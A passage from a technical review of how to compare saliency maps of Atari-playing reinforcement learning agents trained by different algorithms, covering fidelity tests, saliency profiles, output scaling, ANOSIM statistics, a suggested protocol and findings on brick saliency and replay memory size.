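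A test of fidelity can itself be unreliable. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied several statistical measures of reliability to fidelity metrics for an image classifier. One checks whether a metric ranks the saliency methods in the same order on every image. Another checks whether images that score high for one method also score high for the others. A third compares different metrics that are supposed to measure the same thing. The metrics were unreliable, and Tomsett and colleagues thought it would be very hard to find out why, because the model, the saliency method and the metric all affect the result together.

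*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) points out that a metric must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability alone is not enough. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

The Atari benchmark gives an example of this unreliability. For the advantage in Pac-Man, the ranking of the seven original methods (counting the three versions of LIME separately) with black is almost the reverse of their ranking with random values (rank correlation −0.93). A researcher who ran only one version of the test would have reported a clear winner that came last in the other version.

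Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several metrics and trying to understand why they differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives similar advice and adds that researchers should report the disagreements. Averaging the scores is a poor substitute, because a method that scores well with black and badly with random values can have the same average as one that is mediocre on both, although the first would be better for finding out which objects matter.

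### Agents trained by other algorithms

The benchmark used only DQN agents, so its ranking may not hold for PPO or A2C. Occlusion did well on action-values, which partly reflect the value of the state. An actor's logits don't contain that information, so the result is weak evidence of how well occlusion would explain an actor.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the blur method. Greydanus and colleagues designed it for the logits of an actor-critic agent, and Huber and colleagues applied the same formula to action-values. The formula counts an equal drop in all the action-values as saliency, which would hurt the method's advantage results more for a DQN agent than for an actor whose logits rarely shift together. The method's weakness in the sanity check is more likely to carry over to actor-critic agents, because the calculation with random output weights is the same for logits.

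The benchmark also uses only one trained agent per game. The standard deviations measure variation between states, not between training runs, so the benchmark can't show whether a second DQN agent trained on Frostbite would give the same ranking.

In *XRL-Bench*, a later benchmark, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested seven saliency methods on a different kind of agent, one that receives a list of numbers. They trained an actor-critic agent for Dunk City Dynasty, an online basketball game with 520 inputs and 52 actions, and DQN agents for three simpler games, including Lunar Lander, which has 8 inputs and 4 actions.

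Two of their metrics show the pattern. The noise test adds a little random noise to the most salient inputs and measures how much the output changes, so higher is better. The masking test sets the most salient inputs to zero and measures how often the agent still makes the same decision, so lower is better. Both tests combine results for different numbers of altered inputs.

| Method | Actor-critic, Dunk City Dynasty: noise | Actor-critic, Dunk City Dynasty: masking | DQN, Lunar Lander: noise | DQN, Lunar Lander: masking |
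|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 0.952 | 0.361 | 4.953 | 0.388 |
| Blur | 0.951 | 0.364 | 4.847 | 0.382 |
| TabularLIME | 0.954 | 0.215 | 6.179 | 0.323 |
| TabularSHAP | 0.905 | 0.214 | 5.258 | 0.116 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.790 | 0.337 | 5.988 | 0.188 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.766 | 0.326 | 5.963 | 0.203 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.808 | 0.323 | 5.930 | 0.203 |

The last three methods need access to the network. TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues introduced, instead trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent's recorded choices and then explains the trees.

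On the noise test, SARFA and the blur method are within 0.003 of the best result for the actor-critic agent but come last for the DQN agent in Lunar Lander. This reversal would be expected if fidelity depended on the learning algorithm, but the results can't show that the algorithm was responsible, because the game, the network and the number of inputs also changed. The masking test shows no reversal, since both methods come last for both agents.

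The comparison calls for caution for other reasons too. Xiong and colleagues ranked the inputs once by their signed scores and once by their absolute scores, and kept the better result for each method. SARFA and the blur method have only positive scores, so their two rankings were identical and only the other methods could benefit from this choice. Blurring also makes little sense when the input is a list of unrelated numbers. The published results don't include margins of error.

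Beylier and colleagues trained all four algorithms on the same games with the same network layers, but they report no sanity check or insertion test for any of them. They chose LRP as their main method partly because its maps were less noisy and concentrated on the objects. In their own version of Pong, each of the other three methods put more than 60% of its saliency on the background. A cleaner map is more plausible but not necessarily more faithful to the policy, because an edge detector would also concentrate on the objects.

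Beylier and colleagues repeated their measurements with the other methods and found a direct sign that a method can treat algorithms differently. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the frame, gave the bricks in Breakout more saliency than the other three methods did, but only for PPO and A2C agents. They suggest that saliency from the ball and the score display may spill over into the brick area. DQN and QR-DQN agents had high brick saliency with every method, so SmoothGrad made the algorithms look more alike in Breakout than the other methods did.

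A saliency method can also show a difference between policies that depend on the same objects to the same degree. Suppose a DQN policy and a PPO policy both depend 60% on the ball and 40% on the bricks. The method measures the DQN policy correctly, but half of the PPO policy's saliency is noise, which spreads over the objects in proportion to their area. If the bricks make up 90% of that area, they get 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 90 = 65% of the PPO policy's saliency, 25 percentage points more than they get for the DQN policy.

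An investigator can look for this problem by running the fidelity tests separately on each algorithm's agents. Raw insertion scores aren't comparable, since the area under a curve of action-values has a different scale from the area under a curve of logits or probabilities, so each agent needs its own baseline of random maps. If a saliency method clearly beats random maps for the DQN agents but not for the PPO agents, a difference between their saliency maps may come from the method.

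## How to compare saliency across learning algorithms fairly

Suppose the bricks in Breakout are brighter in a DQN agent's saliency maps than in a PPO agent's. The learning algorithm may be the cause, but the two agents may also have received different frames, reached different scores or started from different random weights, and their outputs may have different units. A fair comparison holds these factors fixed or measures how much each one matters. It also has to reduce thousands of maps to a few numbers.

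### The saliency profile

A saliency profile gives each named object its average share of the saliency. Let $X$ be a set of observations, $S_p(x)$ the saliency of pixel $p$ in observation $x$, and $P_o(x)$ the pixels that belong to object $o$. The object's entry in the profile is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \frac{\sum_{p \in P_o(x)} S_p(x)}{\sum_{q} S_q(x)} .$$

The investigator divides the summed saliency of the object's pixels by the total saliency in each observation, then averages this fraction over all observations. For an agent that receives a list of numbers, an "object" is one input or a group of inputs, such as all the joint angles.

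Beylier and colleagues use a profile of this kind. For gradient and blur maps, they take absolute values before computing the shares. Signed scores can give meaningless shares. If the ball scored +5 and the bricks −4, the total would be 1 and the ball's share would be 500%. For LRP, they add a step in which they select the most relevant units in the 512-unit layer, enough to cover 90% of the relevance, make a separate map for each unit, and weight each map by its unit's relevance.

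Dividing each frame's scores by their total before averaging gives every frame the same weight. Suppose the ball scores 9 and the bricks 1 in one frame, and the ball scores 0.1 and the bricks 0.9 in another. The ball's shares are 90% and 10%, which average to 50% in the profile. Pooling the raw scores would give 9.1 out of 11, or 83%, because the first frame would count ten times as much as the second. Either rule is valid, but a comparison has to use the same one for every agent.

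The total in the denominator can cover the whole frame or only the named objects. Suppose one agent's saliency is 10% on the ball, 10% on the paddle and 80% on the background, while another's is 40%, 40% and 20%. If the total leaves out the background, both agents have a profile of 50% ball and 50% paddle. The background is therefore worth reporting as a separate object, especially for methods that put most of their saliency there.

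Shares also depend on one another, because they always add up to 100%. If the ball and the bricks each have a raw score of 20, the bricks' share is 50%. If the ball's score then falls to 5, the bricks' share rises to 80%, even though their raw score is still 20. A higher share for the bricks can mean that the bricks affect the policy more or that everything else affects it less, and only the raw scores show which.

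The profile also depends on the labels. For Atari games, Beylier and colleagues located moving objects from the coordinates in the emulator's memory and gave static objects fixed positions. In a simulated driving task, they deliberately introduced labelling errors at four levels of label detail. Losing an object altered the profile more when the labels were coarse, because each object then held a large part of the saliency. Swapping labels altered it more at the finest level. Investigators should choose the objects before looking at any maps, since they could otherwise define the objects to fit whatever difference they noticed.

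### Large objects and small ones

A large object can have a large share of the total saliency just because it has many pixels. Suppose the ball covers 4 pixels with a saliency of 5 each, and the bricks cover 400 pixels with a saliency of 0.1 each. The ball's total is 20 and the bricks' total is 40, so the bricks get 67% of the saliency, but the ball's saliency per pixel is 50 times as high. If the 0.1 is only background noise from the saliency method, most of the profile's weight falls on an object that may not affect the policy.

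Beylier and colleagues found signs of this effect in their version of Pong. When they doubled the size of the ball without changing the paddles, the ball received a substantially larger share of the saliency even at the start of training. An agent with random weights has not learned anything about the ball, so the increase must come from the image, the network's structure or the saliency method. During training, the paddles' share fell, and the agents learned the task in about 2 million steps instead of 3 million. The fall in the paddles' share may reflect a real difference in strategy, since a bigger ball also changes the game. Each condition had only three agents.

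The average saliency per pixel corrects for object size, but a blur with a radius of several pixels spreads the ball's saliency over the dark space around it, so the ball's own 4 pixels hold only part of the effect. Masking each object as a whole avoids both problems, because the ball then gets a single score however many pixels it covers. Another option is to profile untrained networks on the same frames and report how much training changed each share.

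Comparing algorithms on identical frames removes some of the size effect, because the bricks are the same size for every agent. But if one algorithm's maps are noisier than another's, the part of the size effect that comes from noise remains.

### The same frames, and whose play they come from

If each agent is scored on frames from its own games, the profile mixes how the policy responds to a frame with how often the agent reaches that kind of frame. Suppose two agents respond identically to every frame. Both place 20% of their saliency on the bricks when the wall is intact and 50% when half of it is gone. One agent spends 80% of its time in front of an intact wall and 20% in front of a half-gone wall, and the other does the reverse. Their average brick shares are 26% and 44%, an 18-point gap caused entirely by the difference in frames.

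Agents trained by different algorithms reach different frames. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a classifier to tell which of seven algorithms had produced a single grey frame. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed and false identifications. The average score across the algorithms ranged from 0.73 in Atlantis to 0.96 in several other games. The test frames seem to come from the same trained agents as the training frames, so the classifier may have partly relied on traits of individual agents, and it could also have used the game score shown on screen. Even so, frames from different algorithms clearly differ. In Seaquest, a submarine game, A2C agents visited much the same states as agents from an evolutionary algorithm, while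 agents from Ape-X, a variant of DQN, visited a separate set.

A shared set of frames solves this problem, but researchers must then choose which agents supply the frames. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, let a trained PPO agent play each game to the end and drew 100 frames from the recording. Beylier and colleagues took three frames from each of 10 untrained and 10 trained A2C agents, then kept 50 of the 60. Both times, one algorithm supplied every frame, so the other algorithms' agents may have had to respond to situations they rarely reach.

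Unfamiliar frames can change a saliency map. Guo and colleagues tested PPO agents on late-game frames that expert human players reached after passing the agents' best scores, and compared the agents' maps with a model of where people look. The similarity fell significantly in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge. In one frame from Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's map highlighted a familiar ladder but not a new enemy. The similarity rose in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, where the late frames contain more and faster objects but no new kinds, so the effect of unfamiliar frames is hard to predict.

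Beylier and colleagues checked their choice by repeating the Breakout analysis with new frames generated at each measurement. The two analyses gave similar profiles at the end of training. They differed mainly in the ball and brick shares for DQN and QR-DQN at around 1 million and 4 million steps. The check supports their final Breakout profiles but does not cover the other three games.

A better set contains equal numbers of frames from each algorithm's play, labeled by source. With four algorithms, the investigator can then compute four profiles for each agent, one per source. If DQN agents have a higher brick share on all four sets of frames, the difference does not depend on which algorithm's play supplied them. If the difference appears only on A2C frames, unfamiliarity with those frames is a likely explanation.

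The rules for accepting frames matter too. Beylier and colleagues accepted a frame only if every named object was present and no two overlapped. In Space Invaders, this rule excludes every frame without a shot in the air, so their profile describes how agents respond under fire rather than over a whole game.

### Networks and preprocessing

Two networks trained by the same algorithm can produce different saliency maps, so a difference between maps can't be attributed to the learning algorithm if the architectures also differed. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) applied the blur method to an agent with a built-in attention unit and to an ordinary feedforward agent. In its example, the feedforward agent's policy was most sensitive to the area just in front of the player, while the attention agent's policy was sensitive to the path it was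 about to follow. In the value maps, the score display was salient for the feedforward agent, and possible longer-term paths were salient for the attention agent.

Algorithms can't always use identical networks. Such and colleagues gave all seven algorithms the same three image-processing layers, but some algorithms require a particular structure after that. Ape-X splits into two streams before its output, and Rainbow, another descendant of DQN, has many outputs per action to describe the distribution of returns. The investigator can train a control, such as a DQN agent with the two-stream structure. If its profile resembles that of an ordinary DQN agent, the two-stream structure probably isn't responsible for the difference between Ape-X and DQN.

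Preprocessing determines what a saliency map can contain. If one program crops the score display out of the frame and another keeps it, only the second agent's map can show the score as salient. Small preprocessing differences are common between software packages, and Such and colleagues cite them as one reason agents from separate releases are hard to compare. The agents being compared should use the same number of stacked frames, image size and pixel scaling.

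### Returns, seeds and hyperparameters

A saliency profile changes as an agent learns, so comparing a strong agent with a weak one may only show that one has learned more. Guo and colleagues saved PPO agents at several points in training and compared their saliency maps with the model of human gaze. Similarity rose with game score, and the correlation averaged 0.81. Two algorithms that pass through the same stages at different speeds would therefore have different profiles at any given point in training.

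Such and colleagues saved agents after set numbers of hours, after 400 million and 1 billion frames, and when the agents reached human-level scores, because each allows a different comparison. Comparing agents after equal frames shows what each algorithm learns from the same amount of experience. Comparing them at equal returns shows whether agents that play equally well depend on different things, though similar returns don't guarantee similar play. Matching returns may also mean pairing a finished agent from a weak algorithm with a half-trained agent from a strong one, so it is best to report both the matched and the final agents.

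Training involves chance, so one agent per algorithm is not enough. The difference between a DQN agent and a PPO agent could be no larger than the difference between two DQN agents trained with different random seeds. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents with five seeds per game and found an average correlation of 0.924 between their maps of the same frame. The reported margin of only ±0.001 comes from treating 6,000 pairs of maps as independent measurements, though only 30 agents produced them. The high correlation suggests that PPO's maps are consistent across seeds, but it doesn't show that other algorithms' maps are. Guo and colleagues then averaged the maps across seeds, which removes the variation needed to judge whether a difference between algorithms is due to chance.

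Hyperparameters, the settings an investigator chooses before training, can change a saliency profile even when the algorithm stays the same. Guo and colleagues varied only PPO's discount factor, $\gamma$. In their Breakout example, saliency fell mainly on the ball with a discount factor of 0.9, on the display of remaining lives with 0.9999, and on both with 0.99. By a common rule of thumb, the agent's planning horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 10 steps for 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 10,000 for 0.9999. Losing a life therefore matters little to the agent trained with 0.9, because it discounts almost everything beyond the next few bounces.

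Beylier and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.98 for PPO and 0.99 for the other three algorithms, which correspond to horizons of about 50 and 100 steps. They define an algorithm as its learning rule together with its hyperparameters, as is common in benchmarking. Their comparison is consistent with that definition, but it can't show that the learning rule alone caused a difference. They did vary the replay memory size, and the bricks' share for DQN rose from about 25% with small memories to about 60% with large ones, a difference they would have missed by testing only one size.

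The discount factor and the treatment of rewards apply to every algorithm, so the investigator can keep them equal. Other settings exist in only some algorithms, such as the size of the replay memory in DQN or the number of passes over each batch in PPO, and the investigator should vary these over a reasonable range within each algorithm. A gap of 10 points between DQN and PPO is weak evidence of a difference between the algorithms if enlarging DQN's replay memory moves its own profile by 35 points.

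### More than one saliency method

Using a second saliency method can help show whether an apparent difference between algorithms comes from the first method. Beylier and colleagues found that, in their versions of Pong, gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring all assigned a larger share of saliency to the agent's score display than LRP did. They suggest that these methods are less precise and assign some of the paddle's saliency to the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen. If so, an algorithm whose agents keep the paddle high could appear to depend more on the score than another algorithm, even if their agents differ only in where they keep the paddle.

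The saliency methods should fail in different ways. Gradients and SmoothGrad are similar, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a gradient method and object masking. For perturbation methods, using two replacements, such as black and blur, is more informative than using one. A patch size that suits DQN may suit PPO less well, so the investigator should either fix the settings in advance or put the same effort into tuning them for each algorithm. The investigator should then check fidelity separately for each algorithm.

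### Putting logits and action-values on one scale

Even with the same frames and the same method, raw scores from different kinds of output can't be compared directly. Suppose an actor-critic agent and a DQN agent each choose between left and right, and hiding the ball makes both switch from left to right. The actor-critic agent's logits go from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and the DQN agent's action-values go from (10.2, 10.0) to (10.0, 10.2). Half the squared change is

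$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(2^2 + 2^2\big) = 4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\big(0.2^2 + 0.2^2\big) = 0.04 .$$

The ball appears 100 times as salient to the first agent, although hiding it has the same effect on both agents' preferred actions. Unlike logits, action-values are in units of future reward, and one move rarely changes total future reward by much when the agent can correct it a moment later.

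Dividing each map by its total, as in the saliency profile, removes a constant factor like this one, but it also removes real differences in overall sensitivity. For example, if one actor-critic agent has scores of 4 for the ball and 1 for the bricks, and another has scores of 0.04 and 0.01, both profiles are 80% and 20%, yet the second agent's logits move only a tenth as far. If an agent barely responds to anything, normalisation can also make numerical noise look like a meaningful profile. Reporting the totals alongside the shares helps, though the totals are comparable only between agents with the same kind of output.

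Normalisation doesn't remove the state-value from a DQN agent's scores either. Suppose hiding the bricks lowers both action-values by 1, from (10.2, 10.0) to (9.2, 9.0), which gives the bricks a score of 1, while the ball's score is 0.04. After normalisation, the bricks get 96% of the saliency and the ball gets 4%, although only hiding the ball changes the agent's move. Subtracting the average action-value before comparing the outputs reduces the bricks' score to 0 and leaves the ball's at 0.04. An investigator interested in the agent's choices should subtract the average for both action-values and logits.

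The action-switch rate is the share of frames on which hiding an object changes the agent's preferred action. It uses only that action, so it doesn't depend on the units of the agent's outputs. In the example, hiding the ball counts as one switch for each agent. But the measure is crude. If hiding an object changed the logits from (2, 0) to (0.1, 0), the probability of left would fall from 0.88 to 0.52 without a switch. A DQN agent with action-values of 10.01 and 10.00 might switch after a trivial change. Some switches also have no consequences, such as one from doing nothing to launching the ball when the ball is already in play. Each frame gives only a yes or a no, so a rate near 50% from 50 independent frames has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

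Distances between action distributions keep more of the detail. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s')\big| .$$

The distance $D$ runs from 0, for no change, to 1, for a complete change. The actor-critic agent's probability of going left falls from 0.88 to 0.12, so $D$ is 0.76. A DQN agent that always takes the highest-valued action goes left with probability 1 before the change and 0 after it, so $D$ is 1. These scores are comparable because both measure changes in what the agents would do. But for the DQN agent, $D$ is the same as the action-switch rate and can only be 0 or 1 for each perturbation, while the actor-critic agent can also score anywhere in between. Small perturbations will therefore give the actor-critic agent many low scores and the DQN agent mostly zeros.

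A softmax over the action-values would give the DQN agent graded probabilities too:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}} .$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best action. Nothing in the trained DQN agent determines $T$, and changing it can give the agent almost any score.

| Measure | Actor-critic agent | DQN agent |
|---|---|---|
| Half the squared change | 4 | 0.04 |
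| Preferred action switches | Yes | Yes |
| Distance between the distributions the agents follow | 0.76 | 1 |
| Distance with a softmax over action-values, T = 1 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Distance with a softmax over action-values, T = 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Distance with a softmax over action-values, T = 0.01 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The reward scale has the same effect as the temperature. If every brick earned ten times the reward, the correct action-values would be ten times as large and the best moves would stay the same, but with $T = 1$ the distance would rise from 0.10 to 0.76. An investigator can choose $T$ so that the DQN agent's probabilities are as spread out, on average, as the actor-critic agent's, but that choice is a convention rather than a fact about the DQN agent. SARFA has the same problem because it applies a softmax to action-values.

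The best main measure for comparing algorithms is the distance between the distributions the agents follow, with the action-switch rate as a check. Normalised maps are useful for showing where the saliency lies. Softmax scores for a DQN agent should be reported at several temperatures, and a difference that appears at only one is not convincing.

### Testing group differences with ANOSIM

Once every agent has a profile, the remaining task is to find out whether profiles differ more between algorithms than within them. Beylier and colleagues used analysis of similarities, or ANOSIM, a test that ecologists developed for comparing groups of biological samples. It starts with the distance between every pair of agents' profiles, such as the Euclidean distance, and ranks these distances from smallest to largest. It then calculates

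$$R = \frac{\bar r_B - \bar r_W}{n(n-1)/4},$$

where $\bar r_B$ is the average rank of pairs from different algorithms, $\bar r_W$ is the average rank of pairs from the same algorithm, and $n$ is the number of agents. According to the documentation of vegan, a statistics package for ecologists, the divisor keeps $R$ between −1 and 1. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and if every within-algorithm distance is smaller than every between-algorithm distance, the average ranks differ by exactly half that number, so $R$ is 1. If the grouping is random, $R$ is close to 0.

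Suppose three A2C agents give the bricks 18%, 20% and 24% of the saliency, and three DQN agents give them 55%, 56% and 63%. The six distances within the algorithms are 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8 points, and the nine between them range from 31 to 45. The average ranks are 3.5 and 11, so

$$R = \frac{11 - 3.5}{6 \times 5 / 4} = 1 .$$

To find out how often chance would produce such a value, the investigator shuffles the algorithm labels among the agents many times, recalculating $R$ after each shuffle. *Exact testing with random permutations* gives the formula for the p-value.

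 If $b$ of the $w$ shuffles give an $R$ at least as large as the real one, *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) puts it at

$$p = \frac{b+1}{w+1} .$$

The 1 in the numerator and the denominator stands for the real labelling, which is one of the possible arrangements. With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/100, even if no shuffle comes close to the real $R$. Beylier and colleagues used 99 shuffles and report this minimum, p = 0.01, for all four Atari games. The key to one of their figures gives p < 0.01, which 99 shuffles cannot produce.

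The software they used, scikit-bio's *skbio.stats.distance.anosim*, evidently adds 1 to both the count and the number of shuffles when it computes the p-value. Its documentation describes the p-value as a simple proportion of the shuffles, which would allow zero, but its worked example gives 0.67 with 99 shuffles. That is exactly 67 out of 100, which no whole number out of 99 can give.

The limit on the p-value matters most when there are several tests. Four algorithms form six pairs, and the standard Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0083 by dividing it by six. No pair could pass with 99 shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The scikit-bio default of 999 shuffles lowers that minimum to 0.001 and adds very little computation, because shuffling labels requires no further training or new saliency maps.

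More shuffles don't help if there are too few agents. UW Pressbooks' *ANOSIM*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, works through an example with two groups of three in which $R$ is 1 but p is only 0.1. There are 20 ways to assign six agents to two labelled groups of three, and two of them, the real one and its mirror image, separate the groups perfectly. The same calculation gives the limit for larger groups:

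| Agents per algorithm | Ways to assign the labels | Lowest p-value for one pair of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0022 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

Five agents per algorithm would be just enough to meet the corrected threshold of 0.0083 if the investigator checked all 252 assignments, and six would meet it comfortably. A test of all the algorithms together has more possible arrangements. PRIMER-e, which publishes statistical software for ecologists, counts 105 distinct results for four groups of two but only 3 for any single pair in ANOSIM, a related test that shuffles labels in the same way. It recommends always running the overall test and taking its result seriously.

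The statistical test has to treat each agent, rather than each frame, as one sample. Comparing fifty frames from one DQN agent with fifty from one A2C agent would produce a very small p-value if their saliency maps differed consistently, but the result would apply only to those two agents.

ANOSIM uses only the ranks of the distances, so $R$ measures how cleanly the groups separate and can be high even when the difference between them is small. If the brick shares were 30.0%, 30.1% and 30.3% for A2C and 31.0%, 31.4% and 31.6% for DQN, $R$ would again be 1, although the algorithms differ by little more than one percentage point. PRIMER-e's *PERMANOVA versus ANOSIM* treats $R$ as an absolute measure of the strength of a difference, but $R$ doesn't measure the size of the gap, which needs to be reported separately in percentage points.

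### A protocol

The following procedure compares four algorithms on one game. It assumes that the investigator can train the agents. Someone who only has agents that are already trained can still follow steps 4 to 8, but can't separate the effects of the learning rule from those of the hyperparameters.

1. Before making any maps, write down the question, the named objects, the saliency methods and their settings. Decide whether the comparison concerns choices or predictions of reward.
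2. Train at least six agents per algorithm with the same image-processing layers, preprocessing, discount factor and treatment of rewards. Repeat the training with two other values of a setting specific to each algorithm, such as the size of DQN's replay memory.
3. Save agents throughout training. Select the final agents and a second group with similar returns.
4. Collect 100 frames from each algorithm's play, spread over several agents and whole games, and record the source of each frame. Keep frames in which an object is missing, and leave that object out of the calculation for those frames.
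5. Mask each object in turn, with two kinds of replacement. Record the distance between the action distributions and whether the preferred action switches. Make a second set of maps with a different kind of method, and check the fidelity of both methods separately for each algorithm.
6. Compute a profile for each agent and each source of frames, with the background as an object of its own. Report the raw totals and the saliency per pixel next to the shares, and include untrained networks as a baseline.
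7. Run ANOSIM on all the algorithms together with at least 999 shuffles, then on each pair with a corrected threshold. Treat each agent as one data point, and test each hyperparameter setting separately. Report the differences in percentage points along with the spread across seeds.
8. Attribute a difference to the learning algorithm only if it is larger than the variation across settings within each algorithm, and if it persists across the sources of frames, the matched returns and both saliency methods.

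Training takes most of the time. Steps 2 and 3 require 72 agents (four algorithms × six seeds × three settings). Guo and colleagues needed 300 days of GPU time to train 540 PPO agents, and at that rate 72 agents would take about 40 days on one GPU. An investigator without that much GPU time should cut the number of algorithms before the number of seeds, because six agents per algorithm can support a conclusion about a pair of algorithms, but three are too few.

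## What comparisons across learning algorithms have found

Beylier and colleagues (2025) made the most complete comparison of saliency across learning algorithms. They found that A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN agents had different saliency profiles in all four Atari games tested. In Breakout, the agents with the most saliency on the bricks played far worse after the bricks changed colour. A further experiment suggests that the size of the replay memory accounts for much of the Breakout difference, at least for DQN. Earlier studies either examined a single algorithm or compared several without building saliency profiles.

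### Four algorithms on four Atari games

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each algorithm on each game, 160 agents in all, and measured their profiles with LRP at regular intervals during training. The table lists the objects in each profile and the ANOSIM result for the finished agents. An R of 1 would mean that any two agents trained by the same algorithm had more similar profiles than any two trained by different algorithms.

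| Game | Objects in the profile | R |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Ball, both paddles, both scores | 0.80 |
| Space Invaders | Player, hiding spots, shots, aliens, score | 0.88 |
| Breakout | Ball, paddle, bricks, score | 0.90 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Player, ghosts, lives, fruits, score | 0.93 |

The Ms. Pac-Man list leaves out the pellets, which the player spends most of the game collecting, so the profile can't show how much a policy depends on them. This game still had the highest R.

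A single R for four algorithms doesn't show which of them differ, but its size rules out the simplest pattern. Suppose A2C and PPO agents had interchangeable profiles, DQN and QR-DQN agents did too, and every distance between the two families was larger than every distance within them. Forty agents form 780 pairs. The 400 pairs that cross the families would have the highest ranks, with an average of 580.5, and the other 380 would average 190.5. Of the 600 pairs from different algorithms, 400 cross the families and 200 don't, so

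$$\bar r_B = \frac{400 \times 580.5 + 200 \times 190.5}{600} = 450.5, \qquad R = \frac{450.5 - 190.5}{390} = 0.67 .$$

All four observed values are well above 0.67. The algorithms must therefore have formed at least three distinguishable groups in each game, so the contrast between value-based and policy-based learning can't explain all the differences between them.

The profiles were similar across algorithms early in training. In Breakout, saliency soon fell on the bricks and the score display and rose on the ball and the paddle for every algorithm, before the agents' scores had improved noticeably. Most of the change in the other three games also came early and was broadly similar across algorithms, with some exceptions. For example, A2C agents in Pong had more early saliency on the opponent's score than the other agents did.

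In Breakout, saliency on the bricks then rose again in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed low in A2C and PPO agents. The figures below are approximate.

| Algorithm | Final score | Share of saliency on the bricks | Relative change in score after the bricks change colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 400 | 20% | 0 |
| PPO | 400 | 20% | 0 |
| DQN | 200 | 60% | Approaches −1 |
| QR-DQN | 400 | 60% | Approaches −1 |

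Beylier and colleagues repeated the analysis of Breakout and Space Invaders with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring, using five agents per algorithm. As before, the profiles differed by algorithm, and DQN and QR-DQN agents had high saliency on the bricks. The shares varied by method, so 60% and 20% are best read as specific to LRP.

### Recolouring the bricks

The last column of the table comes from a test that doesn't use saliency at all. Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, let the trained agents play, and compared the average reward over ten episodes with the average in the ordinary game:

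$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}} .$$

An agent whose score falls from 400 to 40 has a $\Delta r$ of −0.9, and one whose score doesn't change has a $\Delta r$ of 0. The lowest possible value is −1, because a Breakout score can't be negative. The test was run on all ten agents of each algorithm after every million training steps.

DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score as training went on, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display or the walls had no measurable effect on any of the four. These changes were controls, since a network might fail after any unfamiliar change to the screen. Of the three changes, the value-based agents (DQN and QR-DQN) failed only on the one that affected the objects with most of their saliency.

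The result is good evidence that DQN and QR-DQN policies rely on the appearance of the bricks, but weaker evidence of what they use the bricks for. The preprocessing converts frames to grey, so recolouring the bricks changes only their brightness in the network's input, and the layout of the wall stays visible. A policy that aims at gaps in the wall could fail because it no longer detects the bricks at their new brightness. A policy that ignores the layout could also fail, because the unusual brightness distorts all of its action-values.

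An unchanged score doesn't prove that A2C and PPO policies ignore the bricks. They may use the bricks' layout but be insensitive to their brightness. Removing or rearranging bricks would test this more directly. Recolouring the ball and paddle would also help, since it should lower the scores of A2C and PPO agents more than those of the other agents.

### The size of the replay memory

Beylier and colleagues suspected that replay memory caused the high brick saliency. DQN and QR-DQN learn from stored experience, whereas A2C and PPO learn only from recent play. The researchers hypothesized that repeated use of old experience amplifies the influence of rare but informative events, such as particular arrangements of bricks.

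Beylier and colleagues trained new DQN and QR-DQN agents with memories of 100, 1,000, 100,000 (the size used in the main study) and 1 million steps, with three agents per condition. In DQN agents, the bricks' share rose from about 25% with the small memories to about 60% with the large ones. Agents with small memories also kept more of their score after the bricks changed colour, and they reportedly performed comparably in the ordinary game. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, which Beylier and colleagues take as a sign that something else contributes to its dependence on the bricks.

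Giving DQN a small memory lowers the share by about 35 percentage points, which closes most of the original gap of about 40 points with the policy-based agents. These figures are rough because there were only three agents per memory size, but the changes in saliency and robustness are consistent with each other.

The proposed mechanism is less certain than the effect. DQN updated after every four new steps, using 32 stored steps each time. If the experience came from a single copy of the game, the algorithm used each step about eight times on average before discarding it. A larger memory spreads this reuse over a longer period without increasing it.

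The variety of the stored experience does change with memory size. At four frames per step, a memory of 100 steps holds about seven seconds of play, during which the wall hardly changes. A memory of 100,000 steps holds many games and many stages of each wall, so the network can learn how future reward varies with the bricks that remain. This may be why brick saliency rises with memory size. But it doesn't explain why A2C and PPO agents have so little brick saliency, because they trained on 100 copies of the game in parallel, so they saw varied walls too. The age of the experience could also matter, since a large memory still contains play from much earlier versions of the policy.

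Whether the buffer result counts against an effect of the learning algorithm depends on what "the algorithm" includes. The size of the replay memory is a hyperparameter, so it would be wrong to claim that DQN in general puts 60% of its saliency on the bricks. But having a replay memory is part of how DQN works, and neither A2C nor PPO has one. For DQN in Breakout, the experiment is most useful for suggesting which part of the algorithm produces the difference.

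### Other possible causes of the difference

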